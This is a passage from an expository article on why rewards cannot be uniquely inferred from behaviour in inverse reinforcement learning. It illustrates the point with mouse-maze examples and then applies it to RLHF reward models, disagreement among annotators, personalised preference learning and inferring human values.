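Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an agent with this reward, planning by the soft Bellman equations, follows exactly the policy π. The proof is short:

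1. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average of V at the next state. The last term of the reward cancels that average, which leaves Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s).
2. It follows that exp Q(s, a) = π(a | s) × exp V(s). The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so the sum of exp Q over all actions is exp V(s), and its logarithm is V(s). The chosen numbers therefore satisfy the soft Bellman equations. These have only one solution when γ is below 1, so V gives the agent's true long-run values.
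3. The agent's policy is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is π(a | s).

The converse holds too. Any reward that produces π must have this form, with the agent's own long-run values as V.

If V is zero everywhere, the reward is log π(a | s). Under this reward, the mouse most wants to do whatever it does most often. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator and point out that it fits observed behaviour perfectly.

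Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The labyrinth has 508 rewards for actions, but the policy supplies only 381 independent numbers. The missing 127 are the values of V, one for each node. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not constrain rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

### Moving the water port

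The choice of V matters when the surroundings change. For example, a mouse might reach a junction with a dead end on each side and a water port in the left one. The mouse turns, licks the wall at the end, and drinks if the port is there. The run then ends. Drinking is a separate state, so moving the port changes where licking leads but not the reward function. In this example, γ is 0.9 and the mouse turns left in 80 per cent of runs.

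The table gives three reward functions that fit this behaviour exactly. Any reward not listed is zero. The last row gives each function's prediction of what the mouse will do once it has learned that the port has moved to the right-hand dead end.

| | Wants water | Wants some of each | Wants to turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for turning left | 0 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Reward for turning right | 0 | −0.80 | −1.61 |
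| Reward for drinking | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Left turns, port on the left | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Left turns, port on the right | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the first column, drinking comes two steps after the turn, so a left turn is worth 0.9² × 1.71, or 1.39, more than a right turn. In the third column, the turn itself accounts for the whole 1.39. The middle column uses values of V halfway between the two. All three therefore get the same held-out score while the port is on the left.

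Some predictions hold even though the rewards remain uncertain. If the experimenters leave the port unchanged and make one turn less pleasant by a known amount, say with a puff of air, all three reward functions predict the same new behaviour, because the differences between them still cancel along every path. Rawat and Rust report that economists have worked out whole classes of such predictions.

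### Reward shaping and the free constant

Machine learning researchers first saw this freedom as useful. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell asked which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the best behaviour. Their answer, as Cao and colleagues recount, was *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it again on leaving, so only the potential of the starting state remains, which the agent can't affect. The V in the theorem corresponds to −Φ.

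Shaping of this kind preserves the best behaviour in every environment because Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus depends on where the agent actually arrives. A fitted table of rewards for states and actions lacks this guarantee, because it stores the bonus as a fixed number calculated for the old maze. When licking on the left no longer leads to water, that number is out of date and the bonuses no longer cancel.

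Inverse action-value iteration leaves a constant free at each node. This is the same freedom, because choosing the constant amounts to choosing the node's long-run value. Zhu and colleagues solve the equations by least squares. A solver that returns the smallest solution makes the rewards at each node average zero. In the example, the mouse has only one available action at a dead end or while drinking, so this rule sets those rewards to zero and gives 0.69 to turning left and −0.69 to turning right. These rewards describe a mouse that likes left turns and is indifferent to water, because of how the solver picks a solution. Where a node offers several actions, the rule doesn't force every reward to zero, but it is just as arbitrary.

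### What can settle the reward

One remedy is to assume that the animal's reward depends only on where it is, not on what it does there. This rules out the second and third columns of the table, which give different rewards to two turns at the same junction. It does not rule out the possibility that the mouse likes the left-hand dead end itself, because a reward of 1.54 for being there and none for drinking also produces 80 per cent left turns.

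For mazes in which every move has a definite outcome, Cao and colleagues found that the rewards on places are determined, up to one constant added everywhere, exactly when a chain of links connects every place to every other. Two places are linked if there is some place from which the animal can reach either of them in one move. In the example, the mouse can reach the drinking state only from the left-hand dead end, so the two are not linked.

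The labyrinth passes this test only because the models allow the mouse to stay where it is. If the mouse had to move at every step, it would alternate between nodes an even and an odd number of moves from the centre. Adding 1 to the reward of every even node and subtracting 1 ÷ γ from the reward of every odd node would then not change its behaviour. When the mouse can stay, it can go from any node to either that same node or a neighbour, which completes the chain.

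DIRL's place-only maps have an advantage over HIQL's rewards for actions, at least for a single map with a known discount factor, but they are less flexible. Rewards on 127 places can't reproduce most sets of 381 policy numbers, so an animal's behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on place. A researcher can check this by comparing the map's fit with that of an unrestricted policy. HIQL's rewards can reproduce any policy, which is why behaviour doesn't determine them.

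SWIRL loses the advantage when its reward can depend on the previous location, because a reward for a pair of neighbouring places is a reward for the move between them. At the water port, its "explore" rewards are 1.0 for leaving, 0.4 for staying and 0.7 for arriving. If we add 0.2 to the reward for arriving, and subtract 0.21 from the reward for leaving and 0.01 from the reward for staying, the changes cancel over each visit at SWIRL's discount factor of 0.95. The predicted moves stay the same, but arriving now has a higher reward (0.90) than leaving (0.79). We therefore can't tell from the recordings which of the two has the higher reward under this intention.

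Even if the data determined a node's reward exactly, we would not know what the mouse likes about that node. The labyrinth models treat the port and its dead end as one state, so a high reward there could reflect water, shelter or a smell.

Observing the animal in a second environment gives more information about its rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that if an agent with the same rewards acts in two environments that differ enough in where actions lead, its two policies determine the rewards up to a constant. In the example, runs with the port on the right would separate the three columns. If the two mazes are nearly identical, however, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the rewards. The animal's rewards must also be the same in both mazes, which is a strong assumption for a mouse that gets less thirsty as it drinks.

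Observing behaviour under two different discount factors can help identify the animal's rewards, but an experimenter can't simply set how much a mouse discounts the future. A deadline the animal knows about can also help, because the same rewards must then explain what it does both early on and as time runs out.

These results depend on the animal's mistakes being informative. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the results also hold for several other kinds of noisy choice, but not for an agent that always takes the best action, or does so apart from occasional random slips. An observer can learn which action is best for those agents, but not by how much. Unless its errors are random slips, a mouse that takes the worse turn one time in five reveals more about the size of its preference than one that never errs.

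Economists usually assume instead that they already know the reward for one action in every state. This *anchor action* supplies the missing number for each state, and the other rewards follow. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which the anchor was to stop reading, with a reward of zero. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions. Setting a mouse's reward for staying put to zero at every node, for example, would be wrong at the port, where staying may mean drinking.

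Rawat and Rust describe a simulation in which Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) trained two methods on demonstrations by a four-legged simulated "ant", then disabled two of its legs. The method that had learned a signal rewarding resemblance to the demonstrations failed completely. The other, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), learns a reward and a shaping term separately and keeps only the reward. Retrained with that reward, the damaged ant developed a new way of crawling. AIRL is guaranteed to separate the reward from the shaping term correctly only if each action has a definite outcome and the reward depends only on place, the same conditions that help in the labyrinth.

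The most direct evidence in real mice would come from interventions such as moving the port, closing a corridor or opening a shortcut. Dopamine measurements might add to it, with the reservations already given.

### A mouse that seeks water and a mouse that fails to avoid it

All of this assumes the researcher knows how the animal turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the link between rewards and behaviour a *planner*, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

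Any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that always work:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the agent in fact takes and 0 for the rest;
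- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with that same reward function made negative.

The reversal in the last pair also works for realistic planners. Suppose one mouse wants water, with a reward of 1.71 for drinking, and takes better actions more often. Another hates water, with a reward of −1.71, and takes *worse* actions more often by the same formula. Both turn left 80 per cent of the time when the port is on the left, and right 80 per cent of the time when it moves to the right. Changing the maze reveals a shaped reward, but it can't distinguish these two mice because they act alike in every maze.

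Preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to reject the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, and a few more lines of code convert the policy into one of the three pairs. The programs for those pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Reversing both planner and reward takes only two minus signs, so a mouse that hates water is about as simple an explanation as one that loves it.

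They also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, both across and within cultures, and that participants in one experiment changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture looks weaker for a mouse than for a person. The shortest way to generate a thirsty mouse's policy may well be a program that finds routes through a maze to a port, which would be much shorter than a list of turns. If so, the shortest program for the planner that "ignores rewards" would contain the same route-finder, with the port as its target, and would only label the output differently. A search for the shortest program would then find the goal, but it would not show which part of the program to call the reward. Some critics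 have also objected that the argument is too strong, because it would equally prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from initial conditions. Neither point removes the tie between the mouse and its mirror image.

That tie may not matter much. If no possible behaviour could distinguish an animal that seeks water perfectly from one that tries to avoid it and always fails, the two descriptions could be of the same animal, and people have good reason to say it wants water. Cases between these extremes are harder because the possible explanations differ in substance. A mouse that runs past the turn to the water port on one run in five might want water less than it seems to, or it might have lost its way.

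Experimenters can get other evidence about how an animal plans. They can deprive a mouse of water, make the port its only source, and measure how often it errs. Because they have good reason to be sure what the mouse wants in this case, they can use that error rate to interpret its behaviour elsewhere. Experiments on how quickly mice learn a labyrinth, and on whether rats prepare for future thirst, also provide evidence about planning. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists several attempts to learn a model of an agent's planning from data instead of assuming one.

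Armstrong and Mindermann would answer that each step relies on an assumption that does not come from the behaviour, for instance that a mouse deprived of water wants water. They call these *normative assumptions* and recommend finding a small set of them. That seems right, and for a thirsty mouse the assumption is about as safe as any in biology. It is much less clear what to assume a mouse wants when it isn't thirsty and wanders about the maze.

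### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Researchers don't expect a mouse to follow the Boltzmann policy exactly, so they need to know how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analysed this for the standard assumptions about behaviour, including Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy. They concluded that a very mild mismatch between the assumed and true behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

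This can happen with rare actions. Suppose a mouse takes a turn 1 per cent of the time and the fitted policy gives that turn a probability of 0.1 per cent. The two policies differ by less than one percentage point and would be hard to tell apart on film. But the inferred value of the turn depends on the logarithm of its probability, so this tenfold difference changes the value by 2.3, which is more than the gap between the two turns in the earlier example.

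The discount factor, γ, is another source of error. If a mouse chooses a port 20 moves away as often as a port one move away, with no other choices on the route, the far port must be worth 1 ÷ γ¹⁹ times as much. That is 1.8 times as much if γ is 0.97 and 2.7 times if γ is 0.95. Sheng and colleagues used 0.97 for the labyrinth mice, and Ke and colleagues used 0.95 for the same recordings.

Skalse and Abate's result shows what can happen, which may not be what usually happens. If the recovered reward map peaks at the water port, the peak will probably stay there despite a modest error in γ. Finer comparisons, such as whether the port is worth more than the entrance, are much more likely to be wrong.

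### False beliefs

An animal may also act sensibly on a mistaken belief about its surroundings. In the junction example, if the experimenters have just moved the port to the right, a mouse that has not found out might still turn left 80 per cent of the time. A model that assumes the mouse knows where the port is can explain this with a reward of −1.71 for drinking, which wrongly implies that the thirsty mouse is avoiding water.

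Economists call the assumption that caused this error *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about where its actions lead are correct. Rawat and Rust note that even methods that never model the environment make this assumption implicitly, because they learn from what happened after each action, not from what the agent expected.

Making no assumptions about what the animal believes its actions will do leaves too many unknowns. In the labyrinth, a complete set of beliefs about where each of four actions leads from each of 127 nodes contains 64,516 probabilities. The policy has only 381 independent numbers from which to estimate both these probabilities and the rewards, so something about the beliefs or rewards has to be known in advance.

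*Inverse rational control*, which Kwon and colleagues applied to problems of this kind in 2020, restricts the form of the beliefs. It assumes that an agent makes the best choices given its beliefs about the world, describes the possible beliefs and rewards with a few parameters, and searches for the values that make the recorded actions most probable. For example, an animal that overestimates how fast it moves would stop short of its target. The method can attribute this error to the mistaken belief rather than to a preference for stopping early, but only if the researcher has included that kind of mistaken belief in the model.

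Alternatively, the researcher can fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumed that servers want only to win the game. Under this assumption, Anderson and colleagues used the players' choices of where to serve to infer what they believed about their chances, and traced much of their suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. The same approach would suit a thirsty mouse in a maze where the port sometimes moves.

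People rely on knowing what the other person has seen, which is simpler. Langley and colleagues describe an experiment in which one character touches a closed box and another looks inside. Three-year-olds can already say which character knows what the box contains. Maze researchers have this information in unusual detail, because they know every place a mouse has visited and when. They could give the model a memory of where the mouse last found water and let it plan from that memory instead of the true map.

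### Short foresight

A mouse that plans only three moves ahead can't take account of a water port six moves away, so at the central junction it would turn at random. If we fitted a model that assumes unlimited foresight to those turns, we would conclude that the mouse did not want the water. Near the port, the same mouse would head straight for it. A model that allows for several intentions might then represent this as a switch from exploring to seeking water, although only the mouse's distance from the port had changed.

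*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models people whose foresight varies from moment to moment. The model learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network sets each policy's weight from the current state alone.

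The shaping term had to be removed because its potentials cancel only in an infinite sum of rewards. If the sum stops after h steps, the potential of the last state remains and affects the choice. Two reward functions that are equivalent for a far-sighted agent can therefore lead a short-sighted one to act differently, so the set of rewards that fit an animal's behaviour depends on how far ahead the animal looks.

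Kim and colleagues tested the model on two simulated tasks with five possible actions each. In one, 52 people crossed a road. In the other, 47 people drove along a motorway and overtook other cars. The researchers held out 8 of the 40 street layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios. The table gives the average log-likelihood per action and how often people took the action the model rated most probable.

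| Model | Crossing: score | Crossing: correct | Overtaking: score | Overtaking: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess among five actions | −1.61 | 20% | −1.61 | 20% |
| Standard AIRL, unlimited foresight | −15.67 | 55% | −4.42 | 63% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | −2.11 | 61% | −2.68 | 65% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | −1.66 | 62% | −1.74 | 68% |
| Mix of depths, varying with the state | −1.58 | 65% | −1.51 | 72% |
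| Imitation without any reward | −0.95 | 69% | −0.62 | 79% |

The fifth row improves on the second, as Kim and colleagues say, but the log-likelihoods of both are poor. Standard AIRL does far worse than guessing because it often gives high probability to actions people didn't take, and the new model does only slightly better than guessing. Most of the gain over standard AIRL is already present in a model with a single limited depth and no shaping term. Letting foresight vary with the state, rather than fixing the mix for each episode, adds 0.08 in one task and 0.24 in the other. A network trained only to copy people's actions, with no reward and no planning, predicts them best in both tasks.

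The rewards are more encouraging. Those learned with limited and unlimited foresight had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, close to the agreement between repeated runs of one method. In this case, the rewards stayed similar despite a considerable change in the assumed planner. The reward also wasn't just a copy of the policy, as it would be with V set to zero. Stepping forward had a higher reward than waiting in all ten traffic situations that Kim and colleagues compared, but the participants waited more often in six of them. Both methods could still share an error, since they have the same basic design and nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

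The researchers compared the inferred depth of foresight with questionnaire answers to check whether it measures anything real. Pedestrians whose depth varied less tended to be more anxious, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their task scores. Drivers who reported more impulsive movement changed their depth more when another car was close ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. However, retraining the model gave rather different values for this change, with agreement between runs of only 0.17 to 0.28. As a stronger test, Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth decreases while the reward stays the same.

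## What does this imply for learning human values from choices?

Developers commonly train AI assistants on people's choices, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to score answers so that those picks are probable, and further training steers the assistant towards high-scoring answers. The usual formula for the picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

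probability of preferring answer a to answer b = exp r(a) ÷ (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

The usual reward model assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann policy of the maze models, with two actions and no future to plan for. It is a single-goal baseline because one reward function has to explain everybody's choices. Preference data usually leave out who was choosing, when, and for what purpose, just as the maze recordings left out the mouse's thirst. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model, including a passing lapse of judgement.

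### How one reward model combines people who disagree

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher, and the developer collects the same number of choices for each pair of answers. The last column gives the rewards that fit these choices best, with A's reward fixed at zero.

| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Total | Fitted reward |
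|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 against A, 0 against B | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The fitted model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to either alternative. It predicts that 58 per cent of people will choose B over A, but only 40 per cent do.

More data would not help. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number, much as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches expected visits to actual visits. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards always rank answers by their average share of wins, a voting rule called *Borda count*. The proof assumes that the developer compares random pairs and that each answer can have any reward. In practice, training a reward model on one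 request also changes its rewards for others, so it follows the rule only approximately.

Answer C changes the winner in this example, even though nobody ranks it first and everyone prefers B to it. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would make the totals 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of this kind is a collective decision rule, even if developers chose it for other reasons.

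Whether B is the wrong answer depends on how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Suppose the 60% majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40% minority value A at 0 and B at 1. B then has the higher average, 0.94 against 0.6. If the majority instead value B at 0.1 and the minority value A at 0.8, with the other values unchanged, A has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.46. People make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

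Hidden context does less harm when it adds independent random variation of the same kind to each answer, because the fitted model then generally ranks answers by average utility. It does more harm when some answers matter much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes it mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it leaves some poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

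### Two purposes in one dataset

The criterion people use to compare answers can also be hidden context. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people picked the more helpful answer, and in another they picked the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each part and to both together, then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

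The model fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52 per cent of cases. The model fitted to the harmlessness data did so in only 4 per cent, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases.

The researchers then trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores, which should be wide where hidden context matters. In one version, the answers themselves explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 per cent for the two parts, so the method detected the mixture of purposes without any labels. Ranking answers by the first percentile of their distributions reduced the jailbreak rate to 20 per cent in this version and 13 per cent in another, with about two points less accuracy on helpfulness than the ordinary combined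 model.

The improvement came from ranking divisive answers lower, because the same models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by average score. This approach suits harmful requests, but it would make the college chatbot even less likely to mention the grant, which also divides people.

Comparisons also cannot determine the scale of these distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. To solve this, it adds two absolute judgements, the probabilities that an answer exceeds each of two fixed standards.

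### Reward models for groups and individuals

An assistant that knows whom it is answering can satisfy more people. Suppose half the users pick a detailed answer nine times in ten, and the other half pick a brief one nine times in ten. An assistant that uses one style for everyone gives people the answer they would pick 50 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one that first learns who is asking. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) argues more generally that choosing after learning the user's identity can never lower the expected reward.

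*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) groups people using a version of expectation-maximisation that assigns each person entirely to the reward model that best fits their choices. In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators from two groups with different tastes. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly.

When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

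Once the groups are found, someone must still decide how one assistant should treat them. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their assistant to raise the reward of whichever group was currently worst off. For one pair of tastes, GPT-4 preferred this assistant's answers to the starting model's 57.5 per cent of the time when judging by the first group's taste and 60 per cent when judging by the second's. An assistant trained on the lopsided single reward model scored 55 and 45 per cent. The other two pairs of tastes gave similar results, but the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 was both annotator and judge.

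The rule also depends on the absolute level of each group's rewards, which choices do not reveal. Adding ten to every reward in one group's model doesn't change the choices it predicts, but it may change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) raises the practical objections that this kind of training is unstable and that several reward models take a lot of computation.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replaced the list of groups with a *latent variable*, a set of numbers that describes one user's tastes. One network estimates these numbers from a few of the user's comparisons, and the reward model takes them as an extra input. In a simulated maze where users wanted an agent to go to different places, a single reward model averaged their goals and led the agent to the wrong place.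 With the new method, the agent could reach either place. When the method also selected which comparisons to show the user, it needed only half as many to perform as well.

In an experiment with language models, Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest one. Their method predicted 75 per cent of choices with a small model and 76 per cent with a larger one, while a single reward model predicted 50 and 47 per cent. However, they had removed the comparisons on which the users agreed, so no single ranking could have done much better than chance. With four simulated users who sometimes agreed, the gain was smaller, from 53 to 61 per cent.

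Later results on personalisation are mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, notes that personalised models do better in some studies, while ordinary ones match or beat them in others. One possible reason is that a network can learn to make predictions without using the latent variable. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in Poddar and colleagues' method when each user provides little data and the reward network is very flexible. The model then reverts to a single reward for everyone. To prevent this, Kim and Kim create an artificial opposite for each user, with every preference reversed, and use the pair to guide the network that describes users.

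Kang's theory suggests another reason. It assumes that all users care about the same underlying features of an answer but weight them differently. Learning is then fast if the users' weights together cover every feature direction that could change which answer is best. Otherwise, any learner in a broad class keeps making serious mistakes, at a rate that falls only slowly. A large group of similar users may therefore be less useful than a smaller, more varied one.

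Many datasets cannot support any of these methods. Single choices cannot reveal a mixture, so the data must record which choices came from the same person. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 annotators produced the HH-RLHF data, but the published data does not record who made each comparison. A newer dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,196 annotators and was designed to capture their differences. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the standard practice of merging annotators' judgements by majority vote or a similar rule, which discards the disagreement before training begins. Asking annotators to rank several answers instead of choosing between two would also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

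### How many choices each person needs to make

How many choices a model needs depends on what they are for. Predicting one person's tastes may take very few. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its personalised reward model was 60 per cent accurate with one earlier comparison from each user, 65 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three. A fourth made no difference. The model can learn this quickly because it is built on the assumption that a user's taste carries over from one request to the next.

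Finding the answer with the highest average utility is harder, because it requires knowing how strongly each person feels. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person who prefers A by an amount L chooses it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−5L)). If 60 per cent of people prefer A by 0.4 and 40 per cent prefer B by 0.8, B's average utility is higher by 0.08. But the first group chooses A 88 per cent of the time and the second group chooses it 2 per cent of the time, so A wins 54 per cent of comparisons. Strong preferences count for too little because the probability of a choice cannot exceed 1, however much a person cares.

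Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by what a training method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Let β be how closely choices follow utility, which is 5 in the example. If each person makes one comparison, the distortion of every possible method is at least

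(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

For β = 5, this lower limit on distortion is about 2.5, so some population would get only 40 per cent of the average utility it could have had. When β is large, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about twice the limit. It can be far higher when developers also require the assistant to stay close to its starting model, as they normally do. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the assistant to win head-to-head comparisons against any alternative. Its distortion stays close to the limit even with that requirement.

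Repeated comparisons can provide the missing information about strength. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider people who compare the same two answers several times. If someone chooses A with probability p and B with probability q, the difference in utility is

L = (1 ÷ β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²) ÷ 2 + (p³ − q³) ÷ 3 + …]

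One comparison per person is enough to estimate the average of the first term, and two are enough for the second, since p² is the probability of choosing A both times. The remaining terms shrink exponentially, so the number of comparisons needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method is to estimate each person's utilities and average them, but the number of comparisons it needs per person grows with 1 ÷ Δ². In the example above, adding up the series gives the right winner only when each person has made at least 12 comparisons, however many people take part.

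Nobody collects data like this. Aiyer and Shao note that one public dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also treats a person's repeated choices as independent, but someone who sees the same pair 12 times will probably remember their first choice and repeat it. Asking people how much better one answer is than the other would be more practical, although their ratings would also contain errors.

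### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Inverse reinforcement learning can also be applied to what people do. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to compare how two groups of people value helping. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A second cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk farther to get onions and kept calling for help. The player could leave it an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for cooking.

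In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group with a neural-network version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Both functions gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino players' function gave more value than the White players' function to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding one. It also favoured more sharing in six kitchens with different layouts.

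Oliveira and colleagues next transferred the rewards to a game in which an agent can keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. They manually replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". The reward for this was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 for the one trained on White players, compared with 1 for having the resource itself. As expected from these rewards, the first agent gave more often. No people played the donation game, so the result shows that a reward function can be transferred to a new task, but not that it predicts what either group would do there, though Oliveira and colleagues propose testing whether it does.

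The study also gives reasons to doubt that the rewards represent stable cultural values. Players within each group differed more than the group averages did, so one reward function per group is again a single-goal baseline. Women made up 78 per cent of the White players but 52 per cent of the Latino players, and the researchers mention gender as another influence on behaviour. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the second round everyone played the disadvantaged cook, and those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than they had in the first. If a minute of being helped can change behaviour this much, a reward function fitted to one round partly reflects the players' circumstances.

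### Which of a person's goals count as values?

Hidden context varies within a person as well as between people. The 60 and 40 per cent in the Borda example could be one person's evening and morning choices, and the reward model would make the same compromise between two moods. A model that allows for several intentions might separate the moods, but an assistant would still have to work out which one to serve.

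The amount of behaviour an intention explains is a poor guide to how much it matters to the person. Someone may spend three hours a night watching short videos and ten minutes on the phone to a parent. A mixture model of those evenings would give the videos a far larger mixing weight, even if the phone call matters more to them.

Economists nevertheless have good reasons to infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as *revealed preference*. People give up time or money for what they choose, but can state their values without giving up much. The approach also gives outsiders no authority to overrule people about their own lives, and it can be used to simulate untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues inferred buyers' preferences from the car market and used them to simulate different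 taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide pollution.

The conclusion about welfare depends on the assumption that buyers choose what is best for them given their beliefs. If they give too little attention to future fuel costs, the model treats some of their mistakes as preferences. It could fit the sales figures just as well and still be wrong about who would be better off.

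Temptation makes it harder to infer people's values from their choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman consider a person who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Their model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward R after a delay of d steps is worth R ÷ (1 + kd). Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, and the café, three steps beyond the shop, is worth 10. Six steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 0.86 and the café 1, so the person heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 2.5. The maze models use a fixed discount factor, so in them the option worth more at the start would stay worth more along the way.

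A model like HIQL would explain this walk as a switch from one intention to another. Evans and his co-authors explain it with constant rewards and a flaw in planning. An assistant based on the first explanation might recommend the doughnut shop, while one based on the second might suggest a different street.

Behaviour can sometimes show whether a choice came from temptation or a settled wish. If another branch of the same shop was nearer to the starting point, someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone there. Taking a longer route to the café to avoid the shop is even better evidence, because someone happy to give in would have little reason to make the detour. Evans and his co-authors also found that people who read about such choices explained them in similar ways, allowing for temptation and false beliefs.

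Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2018) that the main difficulty in inferring a person's goals would remain even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of what the person would do in every possible situation. A perfectly accurate model of people would reproduce their mistakes, so it would only imitate them. To help someone do better than they would alone, a system has to treat some of their behaviour as error, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which part. This is the planner-reward problem in a system meant to give advice.

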